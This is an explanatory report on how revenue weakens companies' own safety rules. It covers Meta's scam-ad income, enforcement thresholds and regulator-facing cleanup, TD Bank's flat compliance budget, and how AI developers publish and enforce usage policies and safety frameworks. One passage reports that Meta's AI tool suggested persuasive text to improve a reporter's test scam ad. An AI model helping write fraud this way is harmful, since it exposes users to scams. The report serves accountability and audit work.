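# How revenue weakens companies' own safety rules, and what would reveal it at AI developers

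## What does it mean for revenue to erode a safety policy?

Many companies publish rules on what their customers, or the companies themselves, may not do. Marketplaces ban counterfeit goods, advertising platforms ban scams and banks refuse the proceeds of crime. Whether a rule repeats the law or goes further, the company usually does most of the enforcing itself, and it loses some income with each customer it turns away. Policy drift is a widening gap between what the published rule forbids and what the company permits in practice. Violating revenue is income from activity that breaks the company's own rules. The term comes from inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which earned billions of dollars from scam advertisements. Such income gives a company a reason to look less hard for violations, and that reason gets stronger as the income grows.

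AI developers now face the same conflict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The best-documented cases come from older industries such as advertising, banking and car-making, because leaked papers, investigations and settlements have exposed what insiders knew. At an advertising platform or a bank, customers break the rules and the company profits by letting them, whereas Volkswagen broke the rules itself and hid this from the officials who tested its cars.

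### Three layers of one rule

An imaginary marketplace's public terms include the sentence "Sellers may not offer counterfeit goods." That sentence is the stated policy. The enforcement rule is the internal instruction for when staff should act on that policy, which here is to close a seller's account after three complaints from buyers. Practice is what actually happens, including how many fakes buyers receive, how long complaints go unread, and whether a banned seller opens a new account the next morning.

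Now the marketplace raises the limit from three complaints to ten. Suppose one in fifty buyers of a fake complains, since most never notice or do not bother. Under the old limit, a counterfeiter sold about 150 fakes before losing the account, and under the new one, about 500. If each item costs $40 and the marketplace takes a 10% commission, its income from each counterfeiter rises from $600 to $2,000. The rule on counterfeits that shoppers read in the terms is worded exactly as before, although each counterfeiter now sells more than three times as many fakes.

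Enforcement can also weaken while both texts stay the same, and an auditor who asked only for the written instruction would find nothing wrong. If the marketplace halves the staff who read complaints and the queue grows to six months, only the complaints that someone has read count toward the ten, and the counterfeiter keeps selling in the meantime.

A policy can fail without any drift. The marketplace might close every seller's account at the first complaint and still be full of fakes, because counterfeiters open accounts faster than buyers complain. The rule would have a serious design flaw, but the company would still be following it as promised.

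### Three forms of erosion

Companies most often weaken a rule for revenue by enforcing it less, and most ways of doing this look like ordinary management. Besides raising the number of complaints required for closure, the marketplace could exempt its largest sellers from automatic closure or ask for stronger proof before it acts. It could also set a revenue guardrail, which limits how much income the enforcement team may cost the company.

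A company can instead rewrite the rule. Suppose the marketplace replaces "counterfeit goods" with "goods that a court has found to be counterfeit". Almost every fake on the site would then be allowed. Anyone who compared only the current rule with current practice would record an improvement, because the marketplace now follows its terms. They would have to compare the new rule with the old one to see the loss.

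A company can leave a policy's wording unchanged but hide violations from the people who check for them, which makes their evidence misleading. Suppose handbag makers employ investigators to search an online marketplace for counterfeits. The marketplace learns to recognize the investigators' accounts and removes counterfeits only from their search results, so they report that the site is clean. Such concealment is worse than lax enforcement because somebody must know about the violations and act to cover them up. Lax enforcement can result from a series of small decisions that each seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

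### Why no company reaches zero violations

Fakes on a marketplace do not by themselves prove drift, because every enforcement system misses some violators (false negatives) and punishes some honest customers (false positives).

Suppose the marketplace has a million sellers, of whom 10,000 deal in counterfeits. Software estimates the probability that each seller is violating the policy, and the company blocks everyone above a chosen probability, the enforcement threshold. With a low threshold, the company catches 95% of the counterfeiters (9,500) and wrongly blocks 2% of the honest sellers (19,800), so about two in three blocked sellers have done nothing wrong. With a higher threshold, it wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the honest sellers (990), but it catches only 70% of the counterfeiters and leaves 3,000 still selling.

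Better software would reduce both errors but not eliminate them, because violators adapt to whatever the company does. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that even its protections against chemical and biological weapons will succeed against attackers who keep adapting. Whether an act breaks a rule may also depend on facts the company cannot see. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, allows customers to look for security holes in a computer system they own, but not in someone else's without authorization, and the two requests can be worded identically.

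A company that sets a threshold decides how many honest customers it will hurt to stop one more violator, and reasonable people will disagree about the right number. This makes drift hard to diagnose, because a company could raise the threshold to the same level for a good reason, such as sparing honest sellers, or a bad one, such as protecting its commissions. An outsider who knew the threshold would still have to find out why the company chose it.

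Published statistics help only in part. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. A little over one appeal in ten succeeded, which confirms that false positives occur, but their number is unknown because most banned customers never appealed. In the previous six months Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts. The nearly eightfold rise could come from more customers, more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold, and the totals do not separate these causes. They also do not include an estimate of the violators the company missed, who have no reason to report themselves.

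### The rules that AI developers publish

AI developers publish one set of rules for their customers and another for themselves. The rules for customers are called a usage policy or acceptable use policy. Anthropic applies its policy to people who use its apps, businesses that build products on its models, and those businesses' users. The policy bans weapons development, malware and election disinformation, among other things, and, like the invented marketplace, it bans the distribution of counterfeit goods. It permits some sensitive uses under certain conditions. For example, a lender may use Claude to help assess a loan application, but a qualified person must review any recommendation to refuse it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar list in its *Usage policies* (2026), which also prohibits political campaigning and real-money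 gambling, two uses that Anthropic does not ban outright.

AI developers enforce their own usage policies. At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and the company may warn a customer, limit the service or end it. OpenAI also monitors use, may withdraw access and hears appeals. Both companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers, and it lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case. Neither company's policy states how many violations, or how strong a suspicion, will lead to a customer losing its account. Outsiders can therefore read the rules, like the marketplace's rule on counterfeits, but not the thresholds for enforcing them, like its limit of ten complaints.

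The rules for the developer itself form a frontier safety framework, a set of published commitments on what the company will do if its models become dangerous, for instance if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for the release of models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

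AI developers, too, are the first enforcers of their own safety rules. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer implements the safety framework, approves relevant decisions on development and release, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework. The chief executive and that officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board. Anthropic has also committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At both companies, executives who are responsible for revenue also help set or apply the safety rules.

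California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

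The framework that a developer files under such a law may differ from its better-known safety policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets the California requirements through separate compliance documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California and the European Union, and keeps the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach. A company could therefore loosen its voluntary document without breaking the law, as long as it followed the legal one. A law about catastrophic risk also doesn't cover everyday violations of a usage policy, such as spam or the sale of counterfeits.

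### Quiet erosion and announced change

Erosion is quiet when the people who rely on a rule cannot learn, from anything the company publishes or tells its overseers, that the rule now protects them less. When the marketplace raised its limit from three complaints to ten, the erosion was quiet in this sense, even if forty employees discussed the change in a meeting. A company can have good reason to keep an enforcement rule confidential, because a counterfeiter who knew the limit was ten would stop at nine. But the marketplace could still show the number to an auditor, or hire test buyers and publish how many fakes they received. If it raises the limit and does neither, shoppers will keep trusting the rule without knowing that it protects them less.

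An announced change must be judged differently, on the merits of the new rule and the honesty of the reasons for it. Anthropic published a new usage policy on October 8, 2026, five weeks before it took effect, and explained it in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The company also kept a link to the previous version so that anyone could compare the two. Luis Rijo, who runs a marketing news site, compared them in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) and found that the company had dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". He also found that another rule had become stricter, because Anthropic had formerly reserved the right to act if it learned of a violation and now needs only to suspect one. Because Anthropic made the change in public, people who dislike personalized political messaging can object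 to the decision and ask whether revenue influenced it.

A change to a safety policy can do harm even when the company makes it openly. Anthropic once committed to keeping the risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts many abandoned commitments in the new version and asks how far the company broke its promises. Both sides can at least argue from the same published texts. The argument from competition also favors continued sales, which is a reason to examine it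 closely but does not prove bad faith.

Announcements usually concern the stated policy, but a company can also announce a change in enforcement. In November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote in its public changelog that developers no longer had to register their applications and that it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Outsiders could see that the company had replaced a check before launch with detection afterwards. In the entry, OpenAI gave no reason for the switch and didn't say how many violations either method caught.

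## How did Meta earn billions from advertisements its rules banned?

Meta's published advertising rules forbid scams, illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, among other things. In November and December 2025, the news agency Reuters revealed how certain Meta had to be before it banned an advertiser, and how much income it would give up to enforce the rules. Reuters drew on internal documents written over the previous four years by Meta's finance, engineering, public policy, legal and safety staff. The reporters, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, won a Pulitzer Prize for their work, and the articles are on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

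Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" that distorted the company's approach. His complaint deserves some weight, because outsiders can read only the documents that were leaked.

### What Meta thought it was earning

Late in 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion. This "violating revenue" included income from illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as from fraud. Staff also tracked a narrower group, "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. They estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That works out to a little over a tenth of a cent per ad shown.

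Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true number to be lower, but he declined to give that number. He also said Meta had made the estimate to justify its planned spending on enforcement. That purpose could well have biased the estimate upward, since a higher figure would justify more spending. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta also said fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue, without giving an exact figure. But fraud is only part of the revenue from ads that break Meta's rules, so that statement could be true even if the 10.1% estimate were exactly right.

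The estimate could also have been too low, because Meta's rules did not cover every scam. In the fall of 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules and the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The ads that Meta left alone included promotions for fake concert tickets and job offers from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. If Meta counted only ads that broke its rules as written, it would have missed income from scams like these.

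Meta appears to have attracted more than its share of fraud. A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than double the figure for all other social platforms combined. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. Other Meta employees, who had studied forums where fraudsters trade advice, concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

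### From suspicion to a ban

Anyone with a user account can buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram, and opening an account takes only an email address or phone number, a name and a birth date. Meta's software then estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters found that Meta banned an advertiser only when this estimate reached 95%. If the software accurately rated a hundred advertisers as 90% likely to be frauds, about ninety of them would be frauds, and all hundred could keep advertising. A threshold that high protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans but exposes users to more fraudulent ads.

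In 2024 Meta began charging higher prices to suspected fraudsters below the threshold, a measure it called penalty bids. Meta sells advertising space by auction. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a shoe shop offers $10 to show its ad a thousand times and a suspected scammer offers $12. Normally the scammer would win, but with a $5 penalty it has to offer more than $15. If the scammer drops out, the shop's ad runs. If it pays, the scam runs and Meta earns at least $5 more than the shop would have paid. Meta would therefore sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one.

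Stone said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower total advertising revenue. If so, the penalty bids cost Meta money, which counts against the theory that it designed them to profit from fraud, although refusing the suspects' business would have cost it more. A price penalty also tends to stop less harmful scammers first, because someone who takes a victim's life savings can afford a surcharge that would ruin a seller of fake sneakers.

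Beijing Tengze Technology was on Meta's list of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, alongside American Express and BMW. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with Tengze, but has not said when. Reuters sent someone to the company's registered address, on a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, and found that the address did not exist.

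Meta's software also selects ads to match users' interests, and it treats a click as a sign of interest. Users who had clicked on a scam ad, including those who fell for the scam, were therefore likely to see more scam ads.

Meta also let some advertisers stay after catching them breaking its rules. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some of the bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. The two numbers come from different documents and may not count the same violations. A company that runs thousands of ads will also collect more strikes than an equally honest small business. Meta could have allowed for that difference by counting violations per thousand ads. A fixed allowance of 500 strikes lets a large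 advertiser run hundreds of scams. Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together brought in $67 million a month.

One employee tried to shame colleagues into action with a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still running more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters pointed them out.

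Neglect probably explains some of Meta's failures better than revenue does. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. They aimed to cut that share to no more than 75%. Scammers do not pay Meta to send messages, so acting on the reports would not have directly reduced its advertising income. In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, then laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone acknowledged that there had been layoffs but said that Meta had since substantially expanded the staff who work on scam advertising.

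### A ceiling on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the Meta team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would reduce the company's total revenue by more than 0.15% in the first half of 2025. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit came to about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution, writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Revenue lost from harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit, so each mistake left less room to stop scams.

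If 10.1% of that $90 billion came from banned ads, Meta earned about $9.1 billion from them in the half-year. The guardrail was about 1.5% of that sum (0.15 divided by 10.1), so even a team that never made a mistake would have used up its allowance after blocking that share of the revenue from banned ads.

In practice it could have blocked somewhat more. When Meta removes an ad, the next bidder takes the space, so Meta loses only the difference between the two prices. Stone also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A finance team may simply have forecast how much enforcement would cost. But the manager presented the figure to the team as a limit, and staff told this will probably treat it as one, whatever executives intended.

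Meta also had targets for reducing its violating revenue. In October 2024 executives presented the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon. After the meeting, the executives in charge of enforcement decided to cut the violating share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

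The first of these cuts, 2.8 percentage points, is nearly nineteen times the guardrail. Meta could have achieved it within the guardrail only if other advertisers replaced most of the lost income, or if penalty bids and other teams produced most of the cut. Otherwise Meta would have had to exceed the guardrail, as Stone's reply implies it could.

Because the targets are percentages of Meta's growing revenue, they also allow the dollar amount from banned ads to fall more slowly than the percentage. Meta's revenue rose to nearly $201 billion in 2025, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), an announcement by BLB&G, a law firm that is suing Meta on the county's behalf. At 7.3% of that total, revenue from banned ads would have been about $14.7 billion, only 8% less than the $16 billion projected for 2024. Under the plan for 2027,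 Meta would still have earned about one dollar in seventeen from ads that its own rules banned.

Staff compared this income with the likely penalties. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. In November 2024, someone at Meta wrote in a document that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to tighten advertiser vetting only when regulators were about to force them to. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta tells investors that its efforts against illicit advertising reduce its revenue and could have a material effect in the future.

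### The China team

China bans Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these companies rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its worldwide total. Meta calculated that about 19% of the Chinese revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

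Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of 2024 the violating share fell from 19% to 9%. Late in 2024 the team was asked to pause its work, a request that a document quoted by Reuters attributed to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the violating share had risen again to about 16%.

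Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order Meta to disband it. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said or done.

Whoever gave the order, the episode works as a natural experiment, because conditions changed roughly as a researcher would have changed them on purpose. Enforcement became stricter and then laxer in the same market, and the violating share fell and then rose. This is strong evidence that a platform can do much to limit scams, even when scammers are inventive. It is weaker evidence about which measure mattered most, because Meta disbanded the team and lifted the freeze on new agencies at about the same time. The newly admitted agencies were at first too small to explain the rebound. They brought in about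 $240 million a year, half of it from violating ads. That half was less than one percent of the Chinese revenue, while the violating share rose by seven percentage points. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since Stone said that scams were spiking across the internet. Figures for other countries in the same months would help to separate the effect of that spike from the effect of Meta's decisions.

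The team's success also cost Meta revenue. Ten percentage points of $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue in 2024. If no other advertisers filled the space, the loss was about seven times what the 0.15% guardrail allowed worldwide a few months later.

In February 2025, managers decided to stop trying to bring the violation rate of Chinese ads down to that of ads from elsewhere. Meta would only try to "maintain the % of global harm" from China, and so would permanently accept a higher rate of violations there. Stone said the company made this choice to concentrate its resources on the most serious harms to users worldwide. This is the closest example in the documents to policy drift in the strict sense, because Meta had narrowed the gap between its rules and its practice in China and then let it widen again. The 10.1% projection measures the worldwide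 gap in a single year, so it cannot show whether that gap had grown.

### Exemptions for partners

Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through eleven large agencies, which earn a commission of roughly 10%. Their accounts had a protection that Meta called "mistake prevention". Meta often took down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as software flagged it, but a flagged ad from one of these agencies kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. An employee wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

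There was a legitimate reason for such an exemption, since wrongly taking down a large advertiser's campaign would cost both the advertiser and Meta a lot of money. Meta's two largest advertisers worldwide, the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, spent a combined $17 million a day, and the documents do not name them as a source of the fraud. But Meta could have protected such customers by name, or taken down flagged ads whenever the review ran late. Instead, it let the agencies share their protected accounts with smaller agencies, which passed them on to advertisers that Meta knew nothing about. Yinolink, an official Meta partner, promised on its website that customers would be 80% less likely to be suspended than with other agents.

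In November 2025 Horwitz tested the system. He told three agencies that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules, and all three agreed. He paid $30 or less for each account, in cryptocurrency. In his ads he asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, and the ads reached more than 20,000 users in a week. Meta's AI tool suggested improving them with text about a "proven system" for ending the cycle of living from paycheck to paycheck. After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted its public directory of partners and put the program under review.

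In May 2025 staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million worth of violating ads in the previous month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month, and first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth had no objection. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts as a result.

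In this exchange, an employee wrote that revenue was the reason for not enforcing a rule against known violators. Outsiders rarely learn why a company enforces a rule loosely. The written reason makes the exchange better evidence of motive than any of the percentages, but it concerns one group of accounts in one country and may not explain the 95% threshold or the strike limits.

In early 2025, Meta tried to change its partners' incentives by paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. The change had not solved the problem by the time of the May sample, a few months later.

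### Cleaning up what regulators could see

In 2018, Meta introduced the Ad Library, a public database, so that anyone could check which ads were running on its platforms. By 2024, Japanese regulators were searching it as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity.

Staff therefore identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. According to Reuters, they described the aim as making bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months the searches turned up fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not adopt the rule that Meta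 feared.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is importantly different from hiding violations only from inspectors, since each deleted scam stopped reaching users. But the library no longer gave a fair sample of the ads on Meta's platforms. If 50,000 scam ads were running in a country and regulators' usual searches found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would leave the searches finding none while 99% of the scams continued. A company trying mainly to protect users would start with the ads that reach the most people, regardless of which search terms regulators preferred.

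Meta then compiled lists of keywords for each country and added the tactic to what staff called a "general global playbook", which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which left out scams Meta had already removed, and so that each search prompted its software to check the results again. Rechecking the ads is an improvement, but it too works best on ads that somebody searches for.

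The playbook was mainly meant to delay customer verification. Staff advised colleagues to offer a voluntary scheme a year before they expected a new law, and to ask for time for the scheme to work. After six months, Meta would verify "new and risky" advertisers. If a mandatory rule came anyway, Meta would ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that verifying advertisers was "commonly understood to be effective" against scams, and Meta could have introduced verification in any country in less than six weeks. Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who failed or refused could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or nearly $8 billion a year at the 2024 level. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but Meta postponed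 the announcement and then canceled it. The documents do not explain why. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it, as they did in Taiwan.

Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside other measures. He also said 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considers verified, up from the 55% given in the documents for 2024. Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025, but the two companies' figures are not directly comparable because Google's is a share of advertisers rather than revenue.

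### The lawsuits of 2026

The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, within weeks of the first Reuters article. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how much Meta spends on fighting scams, how many people it employs to do so and how often it has responded to users' complaints in each year since 2020. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, in April.

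Santa Clara County in California also sued Meta on May 11, on behalf of all the state's residents. Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026) reports that the county accuses Meta of deceiving the public by saying that fighting scams was its top priority. The county's lawyers also claim that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to reach its revenue targets. They make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that a party believes but cannot yet prove. It therefore deserves much less weight than the claims about guardrails and penalty bids, for which Reuters saw documents. In their announcement, the county and its lawyers use "violating revenue" for the $7 billion from high-risk scams, whereas Reuters uses the term for income from all banned ads.

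According to Quartz (2026), Meta replied that the county's case ignored the full range of the company's work against scams and relied on reporting that "distorts our motives".

On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, the money Meta earned from the ads, and a court-appointed independent monitor. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, relies heavily on the documents that Reuters published, as Santa Clara does. The lawsuits therefore add little independent confirmation of the figures, at least until a court orders Meta to hand over more of its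 records.

Meta called Rhode Island's case "unfounded", according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). Stone complained that the attorney general had refused to discuss how Meta protects people in the state, and pointed to wider verification of advertisers, new warnings for users and the removal of more than 159 million scam ads.

Meta had already reported the 159 million figure in May, as its total for the previous year. Like Anthropic's count of banned accounts, this total does not show how many scams remain. It is also not comparable with the 15 billion scam ads a day, because that figure counts each time an ad appeared on a screen, and one ad may appear thousands of times. Stone also said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in eighteen months. That is more encouraging, but people may also stop reporting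 scams if nothing happens when they do. Meta could most simply prove that it met its 7.3% target by publishing an updated violating share, calculated in the same way as the 10.1%.

Meta has also disputed in court what its public rules commit it to. Facebook users who lost money to fake ads have sued the company, and in September it told a federal appeals court that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every misleading ad away from users. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's argument that a phrase about taking "appropriate action" merely warns people that Meta may remove what they post. Meta is right that no platform could stop every scam, but if the court accepts the rest of its argument, users will find it harder to hold a company to its stated policy, even if the company enforces that policy loosely.

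Another dispute concerns Section 230, a US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America argues the law does not give Meta the "sweeping immunity" it wants. A platform has a weaker claim to protection for material it helped create, which may be why Santa Clara and Rhode Island both stress that Meta's AI tools helped write and refine scam ads.

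### The European Commission's finding

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Its investigation found that millions of scam ads had appeared billions of times in the European Union. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess how likely or how severe the harm from scam ads was, did too little to detect the fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. Meta had identified the risk itself, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments.

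The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, a year and a half before the Reuters articles. It has drawn on Meta's replies to its questions, complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities, and public evidence. Its conclusion that Meta's protections were weak therefore depends less on the leaked documents than the American lawsuits do. The announcement gives no reason for the weak protections and does not mention guardrails or revenue from ads that broke Meta's rules.

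The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example through advertiser verification, the measure that Meta's playbook was meant to delay. It also wants Meta to train its ad reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and said that it already uses advertiser verification and had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. Meta can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before any final decision.

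If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta had expected to pay $1 billion in fines, and it earned $7 billion a year from high-risk scams. According to the November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, but even a third of the maximum fine would be larger than that.

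## Why did banks carry money their own controls should have stopped?

Meta's revenue guardrail limited how much income its staff could give up by enforcing the rules. A company can weaken enforcement just as much by limiting what it spends on enforcement, even if nobody considers the revenue from bad customers. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept its budget for catching money launderers flat while its business grew, and pleaded guilty in October 2024. HSBC and Danske Bank had earlier limited this spending too, but some of their managers also wanted to keep the customers.

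### What the law asks of a bank

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. A drug dealer who tried to buy a house with a suitcase of cash would attract attention, so a helper deposits the cash in the account of a shell company, which exists only on paper. The company then passes the money through other accounts until it looks like payment for goods. Each bank along the way knows who paid its customer and whom its customer paid, but not necessarily where the money came from or where it ended up, according to Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018).

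The law therefore requires banks to report suspicions even when they can't prove a crime. They must first establish who each customer is, who really owns it if it is a company, and what the account is for. They must then monitor transactions, which large banks do with software that applies rules called scenarios. When transactions match a scenario (say, a shop deposits more than $50,000 in cash in a week), the software raises an alert for an analyst to review. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. American banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000 and name the person who carried it out.

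A bank's stated policy is not to handle criminal money. Its scenarios are enforcement rules, like the imaginary marketplace's limit of ten complaints, and the public never sees them.

### A flat budget for a growing bank

TD Bank and its US parent company accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true when they pleaded guilty, so the bank has admitted most of what follows. Between 2014 and 2023, its executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which every department, including anti-money laundering, was supposed to keep its budget level from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-laundering program in the 2021 fiscal year than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over that period. The two executives who ran the program presented working within the flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments. In 2019, one of them wrote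 to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed essentially flat.

A fixed budget lowers the standard of enforcement whenever the work grows, even if nobody decides to lower it and the written policy stays the same. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on 100 analysts, who have just enough time to review the 100,000 alerts its software raises. Wages then rise by 3% a year and the number of alerts by 10%. After five years, the same $10 million pays for 86 analysts, who can review only a little over half of the roughly 161,000 alerts.

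A bank in this position can let alerts wait, review each one less carefully, or set its software to raise fewer. There is evidence that TD Bank did or considered all three. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, investigated the delays and found that TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018 (*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, 2024). When a senior executive worried in 2019 that the program lacked resources, the program's head suggested finding ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". FinCEN also found that the bank spent "an order of magnitude less" than its peers on this work. TD Bank neither admitted nor denied these three findings.

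The bank did admit that it intentionally changed its scenarios almost exclusively in ways that reduced the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them. It removed at least nine scenarios, and it added none from at least 2014 until late 2022. (FinCEN credits it with a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, so the period without additions may have begun slightly later.) In about 2011, the bank switched off the scenarios for detecting large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them on again, but it left them off for eleven years.

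### Trillions of dollars without screening

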